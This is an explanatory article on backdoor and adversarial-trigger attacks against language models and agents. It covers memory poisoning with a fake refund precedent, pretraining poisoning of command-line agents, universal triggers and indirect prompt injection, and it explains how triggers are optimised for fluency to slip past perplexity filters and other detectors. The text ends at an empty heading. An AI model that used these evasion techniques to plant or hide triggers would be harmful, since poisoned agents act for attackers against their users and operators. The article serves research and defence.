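# Natural-looking adversarial triggers: how coherence and stealth are optimised, and what detectors can catch

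## What is a triggered input, and who or what checks it?

An adversarial trigger is a piece of text that makes a language model, or a system built on one, behave as an attacker intends. It can be a nonsense string, a rare word, a whole sentence or an ordinary phrase. Researchers first studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers, then on text classifiers and chatbots. They now also study attacks on agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action (a payment, a database query, a shell command) and other software carries it out.

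Attack designers often require text containing a trigger to read like an ordinary query, because odd text is easy to filter out. Where the trigger sits and who can inspect the text determine how much this requirement limits the attacker and what a defender can still find.

### An agent that looks up past cases

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The shop keeps a memory of past cases, each recording a customer's request and how the shop settled it. When a new request comes in, the agent finds the few past requests most like it and gives those cases to a language model along with the new request. The model then decides whether to refund, refuse or call in a member of staff.

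This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) combined a retriever, which selects stored texts relevant to the query, with a generator, which writes the answer using those texts. Their store was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages.

To compare texts, the retriever uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector called its embedding. Similar texts get embeddings that lie close together. Lewis and colleagues used one encoder for queries and another for documents. Agents with a memory of past cases typically use a single encoder $E$ for both, according to Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who designed an attack on such memories called AgentPoison. The agent ranks each stored request $k$ by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that of the new request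 $q$,

$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert},$$

and fetches the $K$ cases with the highest scores.

Suppose an attacker slips a fake case into the shop's memory. Its request contains the phrase "as my neighbour suggested", and its recorded settlement is a full refund with no return of the goods. The fake case is a poisoned entry, the phrase is the trigger, and a later request that contains the phrase is a triggered query. If the phrase moves the new request's embedding close enough to that of the fake case, the agent retrieves the fake case and the model follows it as a precedent. A phrase picked by hand may well not move the embedding far enough, which is why attackers search for triggers by computer. Requests without the phrase retrieve genuine cases and get ordinary decisions, so a routine test of the agent finds nothing wrong. A backdoor is hidden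 behaviour of this kind, planted in a model or its data, that appears only when the trigger is present.

### Three ways to give a trigger its effect

An attacker could get the free refund by poisoning the memory, by poisoning the model's training data, or by changing neither and searching for a string that happens to push the model toward granting it.

In the training-data setting, the attacker plants examples that pair the trigger with the wanted output. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, assume an attacker who decides how the trigger enters the examples and what share of the dataset carries it, but who knows nothing of the model's architecture and has no hand in the training. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, set this apart from a stronger attacker who can also change the model itself, for instance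 by publishing a doctored one for others to download. They write the attacker's aim as finding the model parameters

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x^*,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\big[L(f(x^*;\theta),t)\big],$$

where $L$ is the training loss, $x^*$ is a text with the trigger in it and $t$ is the output the attacker wants. The left-hand term keeps the model normal on clean text, and the right-hand term teaches it the backdoor. When the attacker controls only the data, the victim does this minimising, unawares.

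Depending on the trigger, either the attacker or an ordinary user may supply it after training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of it. They trained small command-line agents from scratch on such corpora and compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker must plant it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request supplies. In the refund shop, a supplier's name could be the trigger, and honest customers would often type it.

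A defender in this setting can search the training set, which in this experiment contained 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A filter on incoming queries has no access to the poisoned documents. These documents also need not resemble the triggered queries. Some were plain prose that stated the rule linking trigger to command, including one written as a routine note on a software change.

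In the memory setting, the model and its training data are clean. AgentPoison (Chen et al.) assumes the attacker controls a few records in the agent's memory and has full access to the encoder. Someone still has to put the trigger in the query. At the shop this would be a dishonest customer; elsewhere it might be an honest user who has pasted in text from the attacker. A defender can check the record when it enters the memory and the query when it arrives. The record contains the harmful precedent, but the query may contain nothing worse than a slightly odd phrase.

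Write access to someone else's memory is a strong assumption, and most later work has dropped it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can neither touch the memory nor send messages as the user, and can only leave text in web pages, emails or tool outputs that the agent may save. One of the paper's six classes of attack, false precedent insertion, closely matches the shop's fake case, because the attacker describes a past success that never happened in the format the agent uses to store its experience. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* (2026) similarly controls only what an external tool returns. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the same route through web search, where a malicious page gets an agent to store instructions that change its behaviour when it retrieves them. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes MINJA, an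 attack that uses only queries to get the agent to store harmful records itself.

The weaker attacker is in one respect harder to detect. Dash and colleagues require the poisoned entry to be retrieved later with no further help from the attacker. The later query is honest and contains no trigger, so a filter on queries has nothing to find. The attacker also needs only one successful write, whereas an instruction injected into a prompt has to be there every time.

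In the prompt setting, the attacker plants nothing beforehand. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings that work on an untouched model whatever text they accompany. The string $\mathbf{t}_{adv}$ solves

$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{t}_{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{t}\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(\tilde y, f(\mathbf{t}_{adv};\mathbf{t}))\big],$$

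which is to say that it makes the target output $\tilde y$ as likely as possible on average over texts $\mathbf{t}$ from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$. Three words placed in front of film reviews cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search needs the inner workings of some model, but using the result does not, so anyone who gets hold of the string can paste it in. Sheng and colleagues separate backdoors from adversarial examples partly on the ground that adversarial changes vary from one input to the next. A universal trigger falls between the two, since it is as fixed as a backdoor's trigger and yet nobody planted the weakness.

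The string need not come from the user, either. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied attackers who have no control over the user's prompt but can send an email that the agent will later open. (They use "trigger" for the whole of the attacker's inserted text, instructions included, which is wider than the usual sense in backdoor research.)

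Their defences also show how much a checker's performance depends on which text it receives. One classifier received the full prompt, including the retrieved email. Another received only the user's instruction and the action the model proposed. If the user asked for a summary and the model proposes to send an email, something is wrong whatever the retrieved email said, and the attacker can influence this second classifier only through the proposed action. But it can miss an attack whose action resembles the user's request, such as forwarding mail to the wrong address. The refund shop would have the same problem, because the customer asked for a refund and the agent proposes to pay one.

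### Perplexity and how a short trigger hides in it

The standard numerical test for odd text is perplexity. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the negative logarithm of that probability measures how surprising the token is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over a text of $N$ tokens:

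$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The simplest filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold on the average surprise instead, which is equivalent.

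Perplexity is based on an average, so a long ordinary text can dilute a short strange one. Suppose a refund request has 40 ordinary tokens averaging 3.0 nats, and an attacker adds five more tokens.

| Text | Total surprise (nats) | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary tokens | 120 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| The same with 5 gibberish tokens at 9 nats | 165 | 3.67 | 39.1 |
| The same with 5 fluent tokens at 4 nats | 140 | 3.11 | 22.4 |
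| The 5 gibberish tokens alone | 45 | 9.00 | about 8,100 |

The gibberish is about 400 times as perplexing as the request, and yet it does not quite double the score of the whole. In general, $m$ added tokens averaging $b$ nats multiply the perplexity of $n$ tokens averaging $a$ nats by $\exp\big(m(b-a)/(n+m)\big)$. Put the same five gibberish tokens into a 400-token email and the score rises only from 20.1 to 21.6, which is why some filters score short windows of text instead of the whole. The fluent trigger hardly registers even in the short request, and a threshold low enough to catch it would catch a good many honest customers too. (The sums assume that the trigger leaves the surrounding words as predictable as before. A clumsily placed phrase also makes the words after it more surprising.)

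### Counting successes and catches

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result. This is simple to count for a text classifier. In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues measure the fraction of triggered texts that get the target label, and separately check that the backdoored model agrees with a clean model on clean texts.

With agents, somebody has to decide what counts as the result and how many tries the attacker gets. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once, on the argument that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. On that count their largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, reached 92.7% with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. Single-try rates can only be equal or lower. (On versions of the rare-string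 tasks without the trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs.)

Success in a memory attack can be measured at several successive stages. The AgentPoison evaluation gives separate rates for retrieving the poisoned entries, for taking the attacker's chosen action once they are retrieved, and for the final effect on the world. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the memory, and report an average success rate of 50.46% over two agents. That figure is not comparable with the 92.7%.

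Judging a detector requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of triggered or poisoned inputs that the detector correctly flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. (Sheng and colleagues use "false rejection rate" for false alarms and "false acceptance rate" for the share of poisoned inputs that the detector misses.) Either rate alone is close to worthless, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. One of the classifiers that Shi and colleagues tried on Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 97.6% of the emails from one attack method but also flagged 31.1% of the harmless cases. Those harmless cases were built on spam emails, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary mail might be quite different. An attack's evasiveness is the share of its triggered inputs that pass a named detector at a stated false-alarm rate.

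The detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Shi and colleagues report one rate for all attack texts and another for only those that would have worked. When they had Gemini 1.5 Flash itself check prompts for injections, it caught 65.1% of one method's attacks but 96% of those that would have succeeded.

Because triggers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check flagged requests. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a day and ten carry a trigger. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will catch nine of the ten and also flag about 100 requests from honest customers.

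### Why text has no pixel budget

In attacks on images, the size of the pixel changes provides a simple measure of visibility. An image is a grid of numbers, and the attacker adds a small number to each. Typically, no pixel may change by more than some $\varepsilon$, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$ for a change $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, people do not notice the difference. The same constraint applies to every image, and an optimiser can enforce it exactly.

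Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Chen and colleagues point out in *BadNL* that one cannot add 0.5 to the word "movie". The smallest possible edit swaps, adds or removes a character, and even that may be obvious or reverse the meaning, as when one extra letter turns "not" into "knot". *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that texts also vary in length, so they have no direct counterpart to the fixed-size change that an attacker can add to any image.

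Jain and colleagues argued that researchers should limit an attacker's computing budget rather than the visibility of the attack. They reasoned that inputs to language models "are not checked by humans", so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. This holds for a chat window without a filter, but not once the operator installs one, and Jain and colleagues tested such a filter themselves.

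Researchers who want a natural-looking trigger have to choose a proxy for naturalness. Wallace and colleagues treated shorter triggers as stealthier. Sheng and colleagues list perplexity, counts of grammatical errors, scores of similarity to the original text, and panels of people who sort human-written samples from altered ones. Perplexity is popular because a computer can calculate it for thousands of candidate triggers during a search, and "coherence" in this literature usually means low perplexity of the whole query. Perplexity does not directly measure whether the text makes sense to a person or keeps its original meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with the small language model GPT-2, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60, "This film is bad" has 237.38, and "This film is goodd" has 1044.97. The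 typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does, even though readers would still understand the sentence.

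## Why do attackers want triggers to look like ordinary text?

An odd-looking trigger can fail in several ways. At the refund shop, a filter may block the request before the agent reads it. An employee reading the logs or the stored cases may notice the strange phrase. An attack that relies on honest customers to type the trigger or pass it on can fail because they will not type gibberish and may delete it from text they paste. Once the shop knows the string, it can search its records for that string and block it from then on.

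Fluent wording removes only some of these risks. It helps a trigger get past a filter, but a fluent phrase that the attacker uses every time is as easy to search for as gibberish. The shop may hesitate to block it, however, if honest customers use it too. Honest customers will only supply a trigger that people commonly write, and a common phrase will also set off the backdoor when the attacker does not want it to. Researchers have tried several kinds of trigger since 2019, and most solved one of these problems but left or worsened another.

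### From gibberish to whole sentences

The universal triggers that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019 were gibberish because nothing in the search favoured grammar. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and replaces the tokens one by one. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector that represents the token in position $i$ inside the model, the search looks through the vectors of the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ for

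$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{e}'\in\mathcal{V}}\;(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}L,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}L$ is an average over a batch of texts. This estimates how far each possible replacement would lower the attacker's loss $L$ and favours the largest drop. It has no term for whether a word goes with its neighbours. For film reviews the result was "zoning tapping fiennes".

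Longer triggers are more conspicuous, but they worked better. One word cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%. Some of the triggers were ordinary words. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence made the model label as contradictions 99.43% of the sentences that did follow. "Nobody" was already the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the dataset, so the search had found a shortcut that the model had already learned.

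Wallace and colleagues ended by calling for grammatical triggers, partly for stealth and partly because researchers can learn more about the model from a readable trigger. Readable triggers are easy to find if their own words are allowed to express the target label. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, added a filter for common grammatical patterns and a penalty on perplexity to the same search. This produced triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and accuracy on positive reviews fell from 0.91 to as low as 0.04. But a review that opens with those words reads as negative, so it is not clear that the classifier made a mistake. Even "bad bad bad" lowered accuracy to 0.38. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words from their search to avoid such triggers.

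An attacker who can poison a model can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes poisoned models in which a single keyword decides the label. The attack succeeded on almost 100% of texts in most sentiment classification settings, even when the attacker did not know which dataset the victim would later train on. The keyword's position in the text hardly mattered. Attackers typically pick a rare token such as "cf", which honest users almost never type.

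A rare-word trigger such as "cf" is easy for a filter to find in a film review. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* with a variant of ONION, a filter that deletes each word in turn and recomputes the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. Their variant flags the 10% of words whose deletion lowers perplexity the most. It flagged the rare word in 98% to 100% of triggered texts on three sets of reviews, and in about 70% on two sets of online comments used for toxicity detection.

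Whole-sentence triggers avoid this. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) used them a year before the keyword attack, for example "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Deleting any single word from such a sentence does not make the text much more fluent, and the same filter caught sentence triggers in at most 1.16% of cases.

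That comparison favours the sentence more than it should. Yang and colleagues counted a sentence as caught only if the filter flagged more than half of its words. The tweets in one of their datasets average 17 words, so the filter flags two or three words in a typical triggered tweet and could not flag most of a trigger sentence of even five words. The result on IMDB film reviews is more informative. These average about 230 words, which leaves the filter ample room, and it still caught only 0.04%. (The filter also flags a tenth of the words in every clean text, so none of these figures is a detection rate at a known false-alarm rate.)

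A person reading the training data has more evidence of the attack, because the trigger repeats. In these experiments the attacker put the trigger into a tenth of the examples that did not already have the target label, so the same remark about a nearby cinema would appear many times. Yang and colleagues expected a repeated sentence to raise suspicion. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) describes its trigger sentences as common expressions that are easy to conceal, but common wording does not hide repetition, and the paper's defence searches the training data for words that recur and strongly affect the classifier's output.

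Labels can also reveal poisoned examples, since a scathing review marked "positive" looks wrong even if it reads naturally. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) avoids this by labelling its poisoned examples correctly. The attack also inserts no trigger words, and ONION had almost no effect on it.

### Syntax, style and triggers made for one input

Hidden Killer, an attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, also inserts nothing into the text. A paraphrasing model rewrites the text to open with a subordinate clause, followed by a subject and a verb, and this sentence structure is the trigger. A related attack rewrites the text in the style of the Bible or poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the style attack as highly invisible, with a success rate above 90%.

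The rewriting sometimes changes the meaning it is supposed to keep. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that begins "No movement, no yuks, not much of anything". The syntactic attack turned this into "When he got no movement, he had no idea", which is grammatical but no longer about a film. An attack that swaps words for synonyms produced "Hey motion, hey yuks, not a of cosmos".

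On news texts, perplexity averaged 107 for the originals, 155 for texts with a rare word, 250 for texts with the syntactic trigger and 2,208 for texts with synonyms. So the syntactic rewrites were odder overall than the texts with a rare word, but the oddness was not in any one word that a filter could delete. The ONION filter cut the success rate of the rare-word attack from 100% to 48.62%, but that of the syntactic attack only from 99.00% to 98.04%. Rewriting the inputs into a different sentence structure worked better against the syntactic attack, lowering its success rate by 36 percentage points in the tests reported in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*.

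A fixed structure or style is still one pattern shared by all the poisoned examples. Zhou and colleagues argued that people could spot this pattern and filter the examples out, so they designed triggers that differ for each input. Each trigger is a sentence that GPT-2 writes to continue the input text. They also trained the classifier to give the correct label when a text is paired with a trigger written for another text. On news, the classifier labelled such texts correctly 91.29% of the time, compared with 44.77% without this extra training.

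When a generator words the trigger differently for every text, nobody can search for the trigger by its wording. But this method requires a much stronger attacker, who must train the classifier and then run the generator on every text to be attacked. It also doesn't help an attacker who relies on honest users to supply the trigger, because they could not do so by chance.

Researchers still usually test defences on older triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on rare tokens, a fixed phrase and Hidden Killer. Good results on those three are weak evidence that a defence works against triggers that change with every input.

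### Rare enough not to fire by accident

A trigger needs common wording to blend in with the text around it, but the backdoor works best when the trigger is unusual. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) uses the least frequent of the twenty most common sentence structures, on the reasoning that a model forms a stronger link between trigger and label when poisoned texts differ clearly from normal ones. Hidden Killer uses the same structure. Rarity also keeps honest users from setting off the backdoor. If a classifier kept misjudging ordinary reviews, users would complain, and their complaints might expose the backdoor.

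Ordinary text can set off a sentence trigger by accident. Yang and colleagues planted a sentence about the cinema as a trigger in a classifier, then tested fragments of it. The full sentence made the classifier give the attacker's label to 95.97% of the reviews that should have had the other label. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" did so for 94.41%, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" for 92.65%. People often write such phrases in film reviews. The classifier seemed to respond once enough words from the sentence had appeared.

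They proposed a measure for this, the false triggered rate. For a fragment $S$ that is not the true trigger, a poisoned model $f_p$ and a target label $y_t$,

$$\text{FTR}(S)=\Pr\big[f_p(x+S)=y_t \,\big|\, y\neq y_t\big],$$

that is, the share of texts with some other true label $y$ that get the attacker's label once $S$ is added. The rate for a whole trigger is the average over its plausible fragments, of which Yang and colleagues picked five by hand for each sentence.

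They then built a backdoor that fires only when three chosen words all appear, in any sentence. To do this, they trained the model on texts containing all three words and on correctly labelled texts containing only two of them.

| Texts | Fixed sentence: false triggered rate | Three-word combination: false triggered rate | Three-word combination: caught by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 63.85% | 8.35% | 1.00% |
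| Amazon reviews | 55.23% | 4.11% | 0.16% |
| Yelp reviews | 72.02% | 5.50% | 6.68% |
| Twitter comments | 88.00% | 8.89% | 0.09% |
| Jigsaw comments | 99.23% | 10.27% | 1.92% |

Most of the remaining errors on IMDB are ordinary misclassifications, since a clean model mislabels about 5% to 7% of such reviews too. Using a combination of words as the trigger also reduces repetition. Yang and colleagues wrote four different sentences around the same three words, and each succeeded about 96% of the time, so an attacker doesn't have to reuse a sentence. The three words still recur, and someone who knew them could search for them.

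The false triggered rate is the chance that the backdoor misfires when a fragment is present, and Yang and colleagues inserted the fragments themselves. A rate of 64% therefore does not mean that 64% of honest reviews would set off the backdoor. That share also depends on how often people write the fragments, which the experiment did not measure.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted agent backdoors that fire when a query contains every word of a set, in any order. They counted misfires on 5,000 general-purpose queries of the kind people might actually send. On Qwen-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, a one-word trigger misfired on 1.2% of the queries (about 60) and a two-word trigger on 0.3% (about 15). The drop helps the attacker, but the queries did not come from the specialist field that the trigger words belong to, where people would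 use one or both words far more often.

Some attackers use ordinary text as a trigger so that victims' own queries will set off the backdoor. Zhang and Pei, for example, chose words that naturally occur together in the questions of a particular group of users. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues used in their command-line agents works the same way. These attacks need words that the victims use often and other people seldom use, and low perplexity matters little. If the user is an accomplice who wants the attack to work, the trigger doesn't need to look like ordinary text, because the accomplice will willingly paste in gibberish.

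### Success that the backdoor did not cause

Rewriting a whole text to make the trigger natural has another consequence, which affects how to read the reported success rates. A classifier may get the rewritten text wrong even if nobody has poisoned it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, checked by giving the same triggered texts to a poisoned model $f_p$ and to a model $f_c$ trained only on clean data. They proposed reporting the difference between the two success rates on the triggered test set $T_p$,

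$$\text{ASRD}=\big|\text{ASR}(f_p,T_p)-\text{ASR}(f_c,T_p)\big|.$$

Some of their results for BERT, a widely used text encoder, are these:

| Trigger | Texts | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Syntax | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Syntax | News | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
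| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.55% | 90.67% | 1.12 |

Across all the styles, datasets and models tested, style changes misled clean models 79% to 91% of the time. The objection is much weaker for syntactic triggers, which misled clean models on 25% to 48% of film reviews but on only about 4% to 6% of news and offensive-language texts.

Shen and colleagues found two causes. Some rewritten texts no longer resemble anything in the training data. A perplexity test put 21.1% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry in this group, which fits poorly with the description of style triggers as highly invisible. In other cases, the rewriting changed the meaning so that the attacker's label became correct. For example, "This is the great work of Polanski" is a positive sentence, so a classifier that labels it positive is right.

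The corrected measure can understate a backdoor's effect. If a clean model already gives the attacker's label to 80% of the rewritten texts, the difference between the clean and poisoned models cannot exceed 20 points, however strong the backdoor is. In the film-review row for Biblical style, the clean model avoided the attacker's label on about 20% of the texts and the poisoned model on about 5%. If the poisoned model also gave that label to every text the clean model had, the backdoor changed the result for nearly three-quarters of the remaining texts. The same calculation for hate speech gives about a tenth. Poisoning therefore added something on film reviews but very little on hate speech, where the attacker could have simply rewritten the text without poisoning the model. Removing the backdoor from the hate-speech model would leave nearly all of the same errors.

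### When naturalness buys nothing

If no filter or person inspects the input, natural wording gives the attacker no benefit and can make the attack less effective. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes syntax and style triggers as stealthier but less effective than word triggers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, rare words succeeded on 100% of texts in all three datasets, while triggers made for one input succeeded on about 94%. A version that kept the fluent continuation but dropped the training that ties each trigger to its own text reached 97.8% to 99.5%, so most of the loss came from making the triggers unique rather than fluent. With the ONION defence in place on the news texts, the input-unique triggers did better than rare words, succeeding on 88.48% of texts compared with 48.62%.

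A natural-looking trigger may also offer little advantage when the surrounding text is itself odd. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower catch rate for rare words in toxic comments to the rare swear words already there. In Zhou and colleagues' offensive-language dataset, the untouched posts had an average perplexity of 2,270, compared with 1,755 for posts with a rare word added, so on average the originals would have looked more suspicious to a filter that blocks high-perplexity posts.

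A trigger's wording also makes no difference to a check that never receives the trigger, such as the Gemini classifier that received only the user's instruction and the proposed action.

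## How is naturalness written into the optimisation, and what does it cost the attack?

An attacker who expects a filter to read the triggered query needs a trigger that works and also gets past the filter. The search that Wallace and colleagues used for universal triggers in 2019 looked only for triggers that work. With a condition on naturalness, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{\mathbf{t}\in\mathcal{V}^m}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(\tilde y, f(x\oplus\mathbf{t}))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad N(x\oplus\mathbf{t})\le\tau .$$

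Here $\mathbf{t}$ is a trigger of $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, $x\oplus\mathbf{t}$ is the query $x$ with the trigger inserted, and $L$ is the attack loss, which is low when the system gives the attacker's desired output $\tilde y$. $N$ scores how unnatural the text is, usually by its perplexity or average surprise, and $\tau$ is the highest score the attacker will accept.

Lowering $\tau$ rules out some strings and adds none, so the lowest loss that any permitted string can reach stays the same or rises, and a stricter condition can't help an attacker whose search is perfect. Real searches examine only a tiny share of the possible strings. When an attack fails under a naturalness condition, there may be no natural string that works, or the search may have missed it. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a perplexity filter, because attackers can improve their searches.

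### Why gradients are not enough

An attacker can adjust an image's pixels by small amounts along the gradient, but can change text only by swapping whole tokens. The gradient shows how the loss would change if the vector in one position moved a tiny distance. A swap moves it much further, so the gradient's estimate for a particular swap is often wrong. Most searches therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one to get the true loss. Trying every string is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $2.4\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens.

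A naturalness condition makes the search harder because whether a token reads naturally depends on the tokens around it. Suppose the attacker at the refund shop starts from "as my neighbour suggested", but "on my doctor's advice" would work better. A search that changes one token at a time has to go through strings such as "on my neighbour suggested", which a strict perplexity limit would reject.

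*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar difficulty. Changing a word early in a sentence can alter the meaning of everything after it, whereas changing one pixel hardly affects a picture. The paper adds that some positions allow more choice of token than others. Many words can follow "by", but "ing" is almost the only natural continuation of "by inject".

Some attacks have no usable gradient for the whole problem. A poisoned document for a RAG system must have an embedding close to those of the target queries and also score as fluent under a language model. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Adversarial Decoding* that the encoder and the language model tokenise text differently. Converting between the two tokenisations is not differentiable, so the attacker cannot simply add the two models' gradients.

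### Four ways to impose the condition

The formula above uses a hard limit, so the search rejects every string whose score exceeds $\tau$. Any trigger it returns will pass a filter that uses the same scoring model and threshold, but may not pass a filter built on a different model. If the limit is very strict, the search may return nothing. AgentPoison, the attack on agents' memories, states its coherence condition as a hard limit.

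A weighted penalty replaces the limit with an extra term in the loss:

$$\min_{\mathbf{t}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde y, f(x\oplus\mathbf{t}))+\lambda\,N(x\oplus\mathbf{t})\big].$$

This is easier to optimise because every string gets a score and the search can pass through bad strings on its way to good ones. But the attacker doesn't know in advance how natural the result will be, and has to check it against the filter afterwards. A penalty can also miss the best trigger altogether. Take three invented triggers and a filter that blocks anything above 5 nats of average surprise:

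| Trigger | Attack loss | Average surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

With a hard limit of 5, the search returns B. With a penalty, A has the lowest total for any $\lambda$ below two-thirds, and C has the lowest for any $\lambda$ above it. B never has the lowest total, so an attacker who needs to pass the filter ends up with C, which works less well than B.

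The exact form of the penalty matters too. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, searched for universal triggers against text classifiers with the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{sem}(\mathbf{t})=-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m}p(t_i\mid t_{1:i-1}),$$

which averages the probabilities of the tokens, whereas perplexity averages their logarithms. Suppose four tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Their perplexity is 2 and their average probability is 0.5. If three of them have a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.0001, perplexity rises to about 10.8, but the average probability also rises, to about 0.68. The string with one absurd token is therefore better by this penalty and worse by perplexity.

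The penalty also covers only the trigger. Xu and Wang thought it unrealistic to make one trigger fit every text it might accompany. A filter that checks the whole query could still flag the point where the trigger meets the text.

Xu and Wang report that their triggers were both more natural and more successful than those of an earlier method without the penalty. If the earlier search had found the best triggers for the same task, adding a penalty could not have improved the success rate. So either that search missed good triggers, or natural triggers transferred better from the model used for the search to the fine-tuned classifiers that Xu and Wang attacked.

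A third approach restricts the search to text that a language model would generate. *Adversarial Decoding* uses a language model to list likely next tokens, and keeps the partial texts that score best on the attack's goals. Each token is therefore among the model's top-ranked options given the text before it. This does not quite guarantee low perplexity, because where only one continuation is natural, even the second-ranked token may be very improbable. Nor does it ensure that the text as a whole makes sense. A variant searches over the inputs to a text generator and uses the generator's outputs as candidates.

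The remaining approach starts from an original text and limits how many edits the attacker can make or how much the meaning can change. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues define a successful adversarial example as one that achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies a set of yes-or-no conditions, which they group into meaning, grammar, character overlap, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. In their examples, changing Shakespeare's line to "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" keeps it grammatical but changes its meaning, while "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious.

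| Condition | What it guarantees about the trigger | Detector it implicitly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | It scores below the limit on the attacker's own scoring model | A filter with a similar score and a threshold the attacker knows or can guess |
| Weighted penalty | Nothing until the attacker checks | A filter with a similar score and an unknown threshold |
| Search among a language model's suggestions | Every token was a leading suggestion at its position | A filter that looks for surprising tokens |
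| Limit on edits or change of meaning | The text stays close to the original by the chosen measure | Someone who has the original, or who knows what the right answer should be |

Detectors rarely have the original text. The refund shop receives only the customer's final request, so it cannot count the edits. Limits on changes in meaning mostly serve to show that the attack caused a real mistake, because the right answer stays the same if the meaning does. According to *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a grammar condition is meant to keep the text from failing an ordinary grammar checker.

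### A penalty that broke the attack

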